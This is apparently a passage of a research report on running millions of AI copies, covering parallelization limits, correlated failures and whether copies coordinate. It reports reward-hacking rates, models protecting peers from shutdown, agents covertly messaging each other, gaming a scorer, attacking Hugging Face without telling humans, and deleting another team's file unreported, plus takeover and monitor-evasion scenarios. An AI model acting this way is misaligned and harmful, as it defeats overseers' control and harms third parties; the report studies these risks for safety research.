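
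More chips would shorten the wait. OpenAI's spending on computing roughly doubled between mid-2024 and mid-2025. If it kept doubling every year while the cost of the same work fell by a factor of four each year, the number of copies would grow eightfold a year and make up the factor of 100 in a little over two years. That pace may not last. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025, so they have been able to grow faster than the total supply by taking a larger share of it. Once they hold most of it, their growth will be limited by how fast factories make chips.

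Shiller expects hundreds of millions of "digital minds" by the early 2030s, and thinks demand will limit their number more than computing power will. But most of these are companions, assistants and game characters, which might each need little computing power. For superhuman AI researchers, the shortage of chips looks like the tighter limit, because there is no obvious point at which a developer would stop wanting more researchers.

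All this assumes that a developer keeps the quality of the copies fixed, which it might not. Each time its models became cheaper to run, it could run more copies or spend the saving on better ones. A company in a race would probably do some of both, so its best system might always be scarce while last year's ran in huge numbers. People could then face a few thousand copies of a system better than any human expert, working alongside many millions of copies of systems that are only very good.

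### A measurement that would settle it

The missing number is the price of a day's work by an AI that surpasses the best people across the range of work Amodei describes. Researchers could find it by giving leading experts and an AI the same open-ended projects, and letting the AI spend $10 on each, then $100, then $1,000 and so on. Other experts would judge the results without knowing who had produced them. The lowest budget at which they consistently preferred the AI's work would be the price of a genius for that kind of project. Dividing a developer's computing budget by that price would give the number of geniuses the developer could run.

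Some of the evidence needed to answer this question exists. *FrontierPhysics* records what each attempt costs, and METR's own researchers have begun judging open-ended work. They found that none of the tests AI had designed were useful, so no budget METR tried was high enough for that task. If larger budgets didn't help either, the number of copies wouldn't matter until a developer trained a better model.

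The size of the computing budget is also mostly secret. Every estimate of OpenAI's tokens relies on press reports or message counts. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies publish how they divide their computing power between uses, and included a snapshot of Anthropic's own division. The outside evaluators Anthropic has agreed to admit would check the figures.

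OpenAI and Anthropic have also both published their models' pretraining loss over time, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan values it for forecasting how strong a model will be at that point. But it leaves out what a model gains from reinforcement learning, and it doesn't measure what a solution costs.

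## How much a million copies can do that one cannot

An estimate like 20 million workers comes from multiplying what one copy does by the number of copies. That is reasonable for a translation company, which can give every copy a different document, but it can be badly wrong for a single project whose parts depend on each other, such as finding a drug or training a better AI.

### Steps that must follow one another

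Computer engineers ran into this problem when they began splitting work between processors, and they describe it with a formula called Amdahl's law. Suppose workers can share a fraction p of a project but have to do the rest one step at a time. Then s workers finish faster than one worker by this factor:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Suppose a project would take one copy 100 weeks. Five of those weeks go to steps that each need the result of the previous one, and the other 95 weeks of work can be split evenly among any number of copies. Ten copies would finish in 14.5 weeks, a hundred in just under 6 weeks, and a million in 5 weeks and about one minute. Going from a hundred copies to a million therefore saves less than a week, and no number of copies can make the project more than 20 times faster. If half the work had to be done in sequence, the project could be at most twice as fast.

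Thinking faster shortens the chain of steps that extra copies can't shorten. The copies Amodei describes work 10 to 100 times faster than people. At ten times human speed, the five-week chain takes half a week, so a million copies finish the project 200 times faster than one copy at human speed would. But if two of the five weeks are spent waiting for cells to grow, a million copies need 2.3 weeks at ten times human speed and slightly more than two weeks at a hundred times.

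Amdahl's law assumes a project of fixed size, but a developer with a million copies needn't put them all on one project. The developer could run 10,000 projects with a hundred copies each and waste much less of the copies' time. Together they would get an enormous amount done, though no project would finish much sooner than if it had been the only one.

### Waiting for experiments

In many sciences, waiting takes up far more than two weeks in a hundred. *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* lists the delays biologists face besides the experiments themselves. They need permission to work with people, animals or dangerous organisms, universities have to agree on terms for sharing data, and reviewers may ask for revisions that take years. The essay also includes the years it takes to train, hire and get visas for young scientists. Those wouldn't delay a copy, but the permissions and the experiments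 would.

AI research has fewer of these delays, but it has some. Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more, although developers can partly avoid the wait by improving an existing model instead of starting a new one. Experiments also need chips, and so do the AI copies that design the experiments. If a million AI researchers had enough chips to run only a thousand experiments at a time, they would have to spend much of their effort deciding which ones to run.

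*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents an economic model in which AI's effect on a field depends on the share of tasks it does, how productive it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. A million copies could therefore transform mathematics but make much less difference to the study of ageing, where an experiment may take a mouse's whole lifetime.

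### Trammell's ceiling on useful researchers

Even if they never have to wait, extra researchers may repeat each other's work. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) sets out the argument of a longer paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, starts from the fact that two identical factories make twice as many goods as one, while two research teams that write the same paper produce no more than one team would.

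In economists' usual models of research, which allow for some of this, doubling the number of researchers may speed up progress by much less than double. But each further doubling speeds it up by the same proportion again, so enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in the next ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

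The new model adds a second ingredient, which Trammell calls parallelization technology. This means whatever lets people or AIs divide research, do the parts at the same time, and combine the results. For the robot factory, it might be a simulator accurate enough to test many changes at once. Software that coordinates teams of AI agents is another example. The amount of useful research then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the means of using them together. If the available tools can keep only 10,000 researchers usefully busy, a million copies achieve no more than 10,000 would.

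Better tools raise that ceiling, so the outcome depends on how quickly it rises once AI does all the research and the workforce grows very fast. If the ceiling rises at least as fast as the workforce, it never limits progress. If it rises more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates explosively, but later. If it rises just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

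Trammell still expects that automated research will probably bring a technological explosion, but says the usual case for one is incomplete because it ignores the ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Nobody has measured how fast that ceiling rises. Copies should be easier to coordinate than people, since a new copy can start with everything an experienced one has learned. Trammell expects this to raise the ceiling a lot. But that increase would happen only once, and the workforce could keep growing afterward.

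One way to find out would be to give larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for the same length of time, and see when extra agents stop helping. Trammell suggests the problem of training a small language model more efficiently. Existing experiments are similar but use far smaller groups.

### Experiments with teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 combinations of model, task and type of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In some teams the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In others a lead agent directed the work, or all the agents talked to each other, or both. The single agent got proportionally more rounds of work, so a team couldn't win just by doing more.

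| Task | Best type of team, compared with one agent | Worst type of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Operating a computer by typed commands | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

The financial task suited a team because one agent could read regulatory filings while another looked for news. In Minecraft, an agent had to make objects in a fixed order. To build one kind of wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and made the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the agent that made the wall did necessary work, and messaging used up effort that the single agent put into the task.

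Kim and colleagues also found that using a team tended to make results worse once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time, because there was little left to gain and coordination still added overhead. The office tasks were an exception, as a single agent completed 63% of them and the best teams still did slightly better. The models tested are more than a year old. Newer ones may coordinate better, but they will also succeed alone more often.

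*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law directly by giving teams of up to five identical agents sets of 20 small programming jobs. In one set, 18 of the jobs were independent, and in another, 16 depended on each other. When the researchers assigned the jobs in advance, teams reached a median speed-up of 2.19 times on the mostly independent set, where the law's limit for five agents is about 3.6. On the mostly dependent set, teams used nearly six times as many tokens as one agent and finished only 13% faster on average.

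When the agents had to divide the jobs themselves, the median team worked at 0.88 times the speed of a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time and erased each other's work, or started a job before another agent had finished the part it needed. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Agents also spent whole rounds sending messages without completing anything. The one advantage of letting them choose was that faster agents could take over from slow ones, which roughly halved the wait for the slowest member.

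Communication becomes much harder to manage as the number of agents grows. If every agent can talk to every other, five agents form 10 pairs and a million form about 500 billion. A lead agent that talks to each of the others needs only one channel per agent, but it has to read everything they send. Human organisations with a million members deal with this by splitting into units that seldom need to talk to each other, which works as long as the task can be divided the same way.

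Later studies suggest that teamwork helps less than it first appeared to. A team usually produces several attempts, and a single agent would also do better with several. *PACE (2026)* points out that comparing a team with one attempt by one agent mixes the benefit of extra attempts with the benefit of communication. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning (2026)* avoided this by giving the team and the single agent the same number of tokens to think with. In tests of models from three developers on questions that need several steps of reasoning, one agent did at least as well as five kinds of team, except when it could no longer make good use of all the text it was given. This exception matters for large projects because no single copy can take in millions of lines of code at once.

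*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems (2026)* found that agents building an application together each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, and more in larger teams. These were modest applications, which wouldn't need a million programmers. The experiments are good evidence of how badly current agents organise themselves, but only weak evidence of how many could work on something the size of an operating system.

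### Copies that think alike

Human teams benefit from members who make different mistakes. If a thousand people each guess the weight of an ox, their errors mostly cancel, but a thousand copies with the same weights may all err in the same direction. Statisticians can say how much this costs. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then averaging n copies is as good as averaging this many independent ones:

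n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors of a million copies have a correlation of 0.1, averaging their answers is slightly less accurate than averaging those of ten independent minds. With a correlation of 0.01, it is about as accurate as averaging those of a hundred. The formula applies to estimates and forecasts, where people average many answers, but not to proofs, where a single success is enough. Even for a proof, a million attempts help little if they all overlook the same idea.

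Researchers disagree about how similar language models' answers are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that models give strikingly similar answers even to open-ended requests, and warned of a long-term threat to human creativity. In its best-known example, models asked for a metaphor involving time gave answers that fell into just two clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) examined the same answers in several ways, including labelling what each compared time to, and did not find two clusters.

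Schaeffer and colleagues also objected that the earlier work compared answers to one question with answers to unrelated questions. Any two replies to the same question will look alike by that standard, whoever writes them. Some similarity remained after they allowed for this. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, so a developer may not need to retrain its models to get variety. They leave open whether the effect is real.

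Writing a metaphor is different from planning research, though, and neither result settles whether a thousand copies would propose the same experiment. Trammell thinks copies today are much less varied than people and calls this a severe limitation. A hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than Einstein and Niels Bohr, who disagreed about it, so similarity could hold back copies of Claude Fable 5 even if each were as clever as Einstein. But Trammell expects the problem to shrink, because developers can alter a neural network far more freely than anyone can alter a brain. With enough investment, a team of AIs might eventually be more varied than a human one.

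### The search through DNA databases

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a previously unknown system in viruses that infect bacteria. This is the largest public example of copies doing science together. According to *Recul's Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first? (2026)*, the agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. They picked out 3,500 systems worth a closer look and wrote reports on 20 of them for people to read.

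One of those reports described what Anthropic named ART. It consists of a previously known enzyme, a partner gene next to it, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool.

This task is close to ideal for many copies because an agent can examine one enzyme without waiting for results on another. The work could therefore be split among 950 agents, with only about 210 enzymes each. Together they did nearly 20,000 hours of work, which would have taken one agent more than two years without a break.

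The laboratory work that followed was slower. Human scientists tested the system and found that bacteria made short RNA molecules from the repeats when a virus infected them. This indicates that the repeats do something, but in mid-October nobody knew what, and nobody had shown that ART can edit genes. If finding out takes a year of laboratory work, the 950 agents will have cut the whole project from a bit over three years to one. That would be very useful, but 950 times as many workers would have made the project only about three times as fast.

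Some biologists think even this gives the search too much credit. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim (2026)* describes a widely shared post, which argued that finding an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post, but Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, called the work "genuinely intriguing".

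There is also a dispute over who found the pattern first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished doctoral work describes essentially the same thing. He had kept drafts and analyses in a private Claude account and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from them, which Anthropic denies. He doesn't accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he couldn't prove that it did. Outsiders can't compare the two findings until he publishes his. If he did find the same pattern, the discovery didn't need 950 agents, although they may still have made it much faster than a doctoral student could.

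How far people guided the agents matters more for judging what copies can do. *Anthropic's Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats (2026)* says Claude made the discovery "autonomously", with only high-level direction from Anthropic's scientists. Anthropic says people wrote the initial prompt and did the laboratory work, while the agents judged for themselves which candidates looked interesting. Mestre finds it more plausible that the search relied on a good deal of human direction and prior knowledge. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, whom Recul quotes, says such systems do "grunt work" very well if specialists direct them, and points out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists.

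Both accounts could be largely true. Experts might have chosen a promising place to look and then left every later choice to the agents. In that case, the experts had to make the most valuable decision only once, and another 950 agents wouldn't have improved it.

### Whether many good researchers can replace one great one

Running many copies helps most when a computer can recognise success. Suppose each copy has one chance in 10,000 of finding a certain proof, and the attempts are independent. With 10,000 copies, the chance that at least one finds it is 63%, and with a million, it is almost certain that at least one will. People would see only the successful attempt, which might look like the work of a genius.

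But if one copy has no chance of solving a problem, a million copies have no chance either. *Does AI speed up research?* describes a model by Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty, researchers at METR, in which agents that improve an algorithm are like robots that pick apples. The robots pick all the fruit up to a certain height, including some that people had missed. More robots would clear the low branches sooner, but only taller robots could reach the rest. As of March 2026, agents could apparently find improvements to leading algorithms equivalent to about a week of a professional's work.

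Many copies working together may make advances that one copy could not, since researchers build on each other's results and many small improvements can make a bigger one possible. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from connecting minds, and nobody invented modern physics alone. But great researchers often contribute by noticing that their field is going in the wrong direction. Colleagues who were all trained in the same way may be slow to notice this, and copies of one model have exactly the same training.

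Someone also has to pick out the good idea. If ideas are hard to check, a million copies produce a million proposals, and choosing among them takes the judgement the copies were supposed to replace. AI may be getting better at choosing. Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI systems, in some situations, predicted which research ideas would succeed better than human experts did. So many copies can probably replace a great researcher where answers are easy to check and already nearly within reach. On other problems a better model would help more, and a country of geniuses, as Amodei defines it, would have one.

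### What would be fast and what would be slow in a struggle for control

If a million copies cooperated well enough to try to take control, their advantage over a single copy would be greatest in work done on computers, in separate pieces, with quick feedback. Searching software for security flaws fits that description very well, as does reading a government's stolen messages. Talking to many officials and voters at once also fits, except that a copy would have to wait to learn whether it had persuaded anyone.

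Many copies would also help defenders with much the same tasks. In computer security, Chan and colleagues expect that attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, a large population of AIs could help an attacker much more than it helped anyone respond, because a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one person after another.

Building things would still be slow, because a million copies can't make concrete set or a chip factory start up a million times faster. In Karnofsky's scenario, the AIs need servers that people can't switch off and enough military strength to win. If they had to build the industry for this themselves, people would have months or years to notice, but not if the AIs took over existing datacentres and weapons or their owners gave them the factories.

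Supervision is also only partly easy to divide. A developer could assign one AI monitor to check each copy, but deciding what the alarms mean is harder to split up. If monitors raised a false alarm about one copy in 10,000 each day, a million copies would produce a hundred false alarms daily, and people would have to pick out any real ones before deciding whether to shut anything down. Monitors with the same weights as the copies they watch might also all miss the same warning sign, in which case a few monitors built by another company could help more than another million of the same kind.

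## Whether the copies would share aims and act together

A thousand copies of a model all have the same character, so every copy is sound if training went well, and every copy has the same flaw if training left one. A company that hires a thousand people gets a mix of characters, and a few of those people may turn out to be thieves.

In his interview with Rodriguez, Kokotajlo estimated that a few companies running a million copies each would amount to about ten minds. He added that nobody currently decides those minds' values, because nobody has solved alignment. Suppose, for illustration, that each separately trained mind has a 10% chance of turning out hostile. Among a million such minds, about 100,000 would be hostile and the other 900,000 could oppose them. With ten minds, there is a 35% chance that none is hostile and a 65% chance that at least one is, and each hostile mind would account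 for about a tenth of all copies. With one mind, there is a 10% chance that every copy is hostile. The expected share of hostile copies is 10% in all three cases, but with fewer minds, very good and very bad outcomes are both more likely.

Copying also helps the developer. Engineers who find a flaw in one copy know that the others have it too, and they can replace the weights of all the copies at once. But this works only if they find the flaw and can still replace the copies, which might resist.

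Copies with identical weights may still have different aims, though. The weights determine how a copy tends to respond to a situation, and what it wants may depend on the situation it is in. If training teaches a model to care about the score on its own task, all the copies share that disposition, but each cares about a different score. Two such copies competing for one prize would be rivals. Karnofsky's argument works only if every copy aims for the same outcome.

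### What a small failure rate becomes

Researchers have measured in some detail one kind of bad behaviour called reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating instead of doing the task. The security company Gray Swan began publishing its measurements in December 2026. The score in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The tracker's pages give the rates for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and the other rates come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

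| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Cases in a million runs at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8,000 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 41,000 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80,000 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509,000 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628,000 |

Even the best model would cheat thousands of times in a million runs like these. But Gray Swan built the scenarios to test for cheating, and most ordinary tasks offer less incentive to cheat, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. Nobody has a good figure there. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public complaints from users about misbehaving agents and rates 121 as severe, but the complaints are unverified, and nobody knows how many runs they came from.

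The same average over 25 scenarios can also result from very different patterns. A model that cheats in 0.8% of runs in every scenario has the same average as one that cheats in 20% of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. If a developer then gave a million copies of the second model the one kind of task on which it cheats, they would produce 200,000 cases of cheating, compared with 8,000 for the first model.

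### Scattered failures and simultaneous ones

If each copy has a 0.8% chance of cheating and the copies cheat independently of one another, a million runs will almost always produce between 7,700 and 8,300 cases of cheating. A developer could plan for that, as a bank plans for a certain amount of fraud, and could have a second copy check each piece of work. If the checker also failed only 0.8% of the time, independently of the first copy, about 64 cases would get through.

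The same average could come from a flaw that stays hidden until something sets it off. Suppose there is a 0.8% chance of an event that makes every copy misbehave. The expected number of failures is again 8,000, but the actual number is either zero or a million. Using a second copy to check the first would not help, because the event would make both misbehave. The trigger could be a date, a piece of news, a change to the software that all the copies use, or a model's conclusion that nobody can stop it any longer.

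Testing is much better at finding failures scattered across runs than failures confined to rare situations. A few thousand runs will reveal a failure rate of 0.8%. But if a flaw appears in only one situation in 100,000, a developer who tests a thousand different situations has about a 1% chance of finding it. Testers also can't stage some of the situations that matter most, such as one in which the copies really could take control.

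A failure can also begin in a few copies and spread to the rest. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, including agents that rarely cheated when working alone.

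Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled "rejected", and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer had turned it down. Cheating also carried over to new problems. When given one with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing.

Vaid also connected agents in networks of 256, in which 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If every agent that saw another cheat had a 44% chance of cheating too, cheating would spread when each cheater's work reached three others, producing 1.32 new cheaters on average. It would die out when the work reached only two, producing 0.88. This rough calculation treats cheating like an infection, but it suggests that a developer might do better to limit which copies can read each other's work than to punish cheating afterwards. Such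 limits would also greatly hinder the copies' useful work together, most of which would depend on sharing results.

### Where the shared habits come from

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found that every model it checked for cheating had cheated. In its cybersecurity tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6% and Claude Opus 4.7 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Models from the same company also tended to break the rules in similar ways. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute concluded that training techniques substantially shape this behaviour, so greater ability alone doesn't explain it.

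This supports the idea that copies of one model share a character, and it suggests that related models share it too. It is also moderately good news, because developers choose how to train their models. The large gap between the best and worst models in Gray Swan's tests also suggests that these choices matter.

Asking the copies what they have done is not a reliable check. When researchers at Britain's AISI asked models about their own attempts to cheat, the models described them as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was allowed, perhaps because they had misunderstood the rules. Another copy with the same weights could easily make the same mistake.

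### Cooperating without communicating

A developer might try to keep copies from conspiring by never letting them talk to each other. There is an old argument that this wouldn't be enough. Suppose two copies that can't communicate must each choose whether to cooperate with the other or betray it. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and the usual advice is to betray, because betrayal earns more points whatever the other player does.

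A copy might reason differently. The mind in the other room has the same weights and faces the same choice, so it will probably reach the same conclusion. Let q be the probability that both make the same choice. The expected scores are then:

cooperate: 3q

betray: q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q

Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when q is greater than 5/7, or about 71%. Two strangers have little reason to be that sure of each other, but two copies of one model might have good reason. Douglas Hofstadter popularised this way of thinking in the 1980s and called it superrationality.

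The standard objection is that one copy's choice doesn't cause the other's, so betrayal still earns more whatever the other copy does. Philosophers haven't settled the dispute, but experiments can still show how models actually reason when they face copies of themselves, which is what people who want to control AI systems need to know.

The dilemma also arises only because each copy wants points for itself. If both wanted the highest total, they would cooperate, since 6 points are better than 5 or 2. Copies of a model that all wanted the same hostile outcome would therefore be willing to help each other without superrationality.

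Copies that couldn't communicate would still have to choose the same plan and the same moment to act, and large numbers make that harder. If 90% of a million copies independently settled on the same moment, the other 100,000 would act at different times, and the early ones would reveal the plan. Even if only one copy in 10,000 acted too soon, people would see a hundred attempts. Karnofsky expects hostile AIs to behave well until they can win, but a million copies would have to be extraordinarily consistent to do that without communicating.

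*The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) tested whether models cooperate differently when told they are playing against themselves. Four models played a game over several rounds in which each player chose how much to put into a common pot, which then grew and was shared equally. The researchers told some models that the other players were AI agents and told others that they were playing against themselves. Models told they were playing against themselves cooperated more in some settings and less in others, so the results don't suggest a dependable loyalty to copies. The models were also much weaker than today's, and they played for points that had no use outside the game.

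In 2026, Potter, Crispino and colleagues studied a more worrying form of solidarity. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, they gave models tasks in which following instructions could lead to another AI being shut down. The models sometimes protected the other AI without being asked, for example by giving it a better score than it had earned. This matters for any plan to have AIs supervise each other. Staged scenarios can't show how often this would happen in real work, and the best evidence on that comes from an accident.

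### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. It intended each agent to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found ways to communicate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and looked for ways to cheat. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened between 7 and 13 July from the messages and from about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning.

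Many of the agents had impossible tasks because the test contained mistakes. Its makers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way. The agents tried to get the automatic scorer to pass them anyway. Within hours, they had found a way to cheat that would have worked, but they believed the scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them. Hundreds of agents therefore spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI hadn't set up, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scorer worked.

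They organised themselves quickly. The agent that started the main message board was running out of its computing budget, so it passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became a manager. It divided the research into several projects, appointed agents to lead them, and sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. The project leaders often handed parts of their work to others. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received work that traced back to this manager. Other agents coordinated the attack itself and assigned each participant a part.

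The agents also invented rules as they needed them. They set up mailboxes, named owners for shared files, and agreed on words to ask others to wait or to block a plan. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

Some agents gave up their own chances for the group. Some experiments could reveal something about the scorer only if an agent ended its run or risked wrecking its task. Recruiters looked for volunteers among agents that had little budget left or believed they had already disqualified themselves. One agent still had a very large budget but believed it was disqualified. After others urged it to go ahead, it reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another promised to take part, tried to delay by two hours, and seems to have given in when a fellow agent argued that the information would "save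 hundreds".

These sacrifices were smaller than they sound, since an agent that expects to fail has little to lose. The agent that first proposed one of the risky experiments later prepared to run it on itself, but cancelled minutes before submitting its task because it decided the risk to its own score was too great.

The agents coordinated poorly and sometimes disagreed about what to do. They overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait. One announced a risky plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none arrived. Another found that its files had been changed and suspected another agent of being reckless or malicious. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to join. When an agent asked permission to email a researcher from a compromised account, a second agent vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first obeyed.

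None of them told a human. METR's search found only three to six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their job, and others didn't see an easy way to do it. Some took their concerns to the message board instead, treating it as the proper authority.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in, although many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that it should continue because the task was impossible and there were "peers doing it". This looks a lot like Vaid's later experiments, in which agents treated their peers' behaviour as permission.

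### Why the agents cooperated

About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one internal OpenAI model that METR describes as highly persistent. Several details suggest that being copies helped them cooperate. Agents understood very terse messages that seemed to lack the necessary context, which METR thinks may be because they were the same or similar AIs working on similar tasks. Agents also came up with the same ideas independently. One set up a message board about five hours before another agent, unaware of it, set up the main one. Two agents invented mailboxes several hours apart.

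The tendency also predates the incident. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months* that OpenAI's staff traced it to early May, when agents in training began leaving notes for each other. OpenAI shut that channel down in early July, and within days new agents had built another. OpenAI says it had erased the old messages, so the new agents can't have learned this from them. If the habit is in the weights, one would expect it to keep returning in new copies.

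But the remaining 5% were copies of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and they joined in too, so the agents didn't need identical weights to cooperate. One researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they helped even if they had no particular loyalty to their own copies. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini he wasn't especially surprised, because developers increasingly build agents to work together.

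The agents also had a common interest. METR used AI tools to classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 sought information about the scorer or access to it. Only 21 mentioned helping their peers or the group. Nearly all the agents could benefit from the same general way of cheating, and one agent's success didn't reduce another's. METR saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing, but the agents rarely had much reason to compete.

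Many agents had more than one reason, and 66 of the same 100 showed a wider interest in obtaining infrastructure or login details. That fits the argument of Amodei's critics that capable systems gather resources as a means to other ends, though these agents were still only trying to get a test score.

A weakness of METR's account is that the records were far too long for people to read, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These assistants made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and in one case failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. METR found no sign that the assistants lied but couldn't rule it out. A developer with a million copies would have to rely on AI investigators far more heavily.

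### What might divide them

The best evidence that copies wouldn't automatically act together is how much instructions change a model's behavior. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models the same 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of runs without a warning, and in 8.5% when given a list of forbidden actions and a threat of automatic failure. Each model's weights stayed the same, so copies that received the warning behaved quite differently from copies that didn't. Instructions didn't control behavior reliably, though. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and a warning made four models cheat more often.

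Copies in a country of geniuses would differ by much more than a paragraph of instructions. One might have spent three months designing a drug while another audited the company's accounts. Each would have its own memories and colleagues, and some might also have different weights because they had extra training for their jobs. Developers could also reward some copies for finding faults in the work of others.

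The Hugging Face case doesn't test any of this. All the agents had the same kind of task, the same examiner and, in many cases, the same unsolvable problem. Tens of thousands of others never appeared on the board, and nobody knows whether they would have joined if they had found it. Millions of copies serving different customers would have much less in common. But the copies that matter most for control would be those doing AI research inside the developer. They would be more like the agents in July, with one employer, one set of computers and closely related goals.

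It seems fairly safe to conclude that copies of today's models will cooperate, even against their instructions, when they are in the same situation and can all gain from cooperating. Scattered cheating can also become common once copies see each other's work. Neither finding shows that copies have a lasting aim that would unite them across different jobs. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, an aim that ends with the test. Karnofsky's argument requires much more than a brief shared aim, but a serious accident might not, since hundreds of agents with only a trivial aim in common were able to break into a real company.

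But a flaw can outlast the copies that have it. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems doing AI research could "poison" the development of their successors. A habit that began as a way to pass tests might then spread to models with very different jobs. InternetUA also mentions an August study by Anthropic in which models that learned to cheat in training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

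### How to find out

The most useful experiment would give copies opposing goals. Researchers could have one group of copies defend a computer system and another attack it, reward each group only when the other loses, and give them a way to communicate that neither is supposed to use. If the copies competed honestly, different tasks would be enough to divide them. If they agreed to fake the contest, identical weights would be a much more serious danger than the July attack has shown. Researchers could separate the effect of being copies from a general readiness to collaborate by repeating the experiment with models from different companies and sometimes lying to the models about which model they faced.

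A related test would measure whether copies report each other. Researchers could plant known misconduct in the work of one copy and see how often a second copy with the same weights catches and reports it, compared with a model from another developer. The July agents give a rough starting point, since none of the 1,200 told anyone. If each had independently had even a 0.25% chance of doing so, there was a 95% chance that at least one would have. But some had seen no easy way to report, which a developer could provide. Among a million copies, a reporting rate of one in a thousand would bring a thousand warnings if the copies decided independently.

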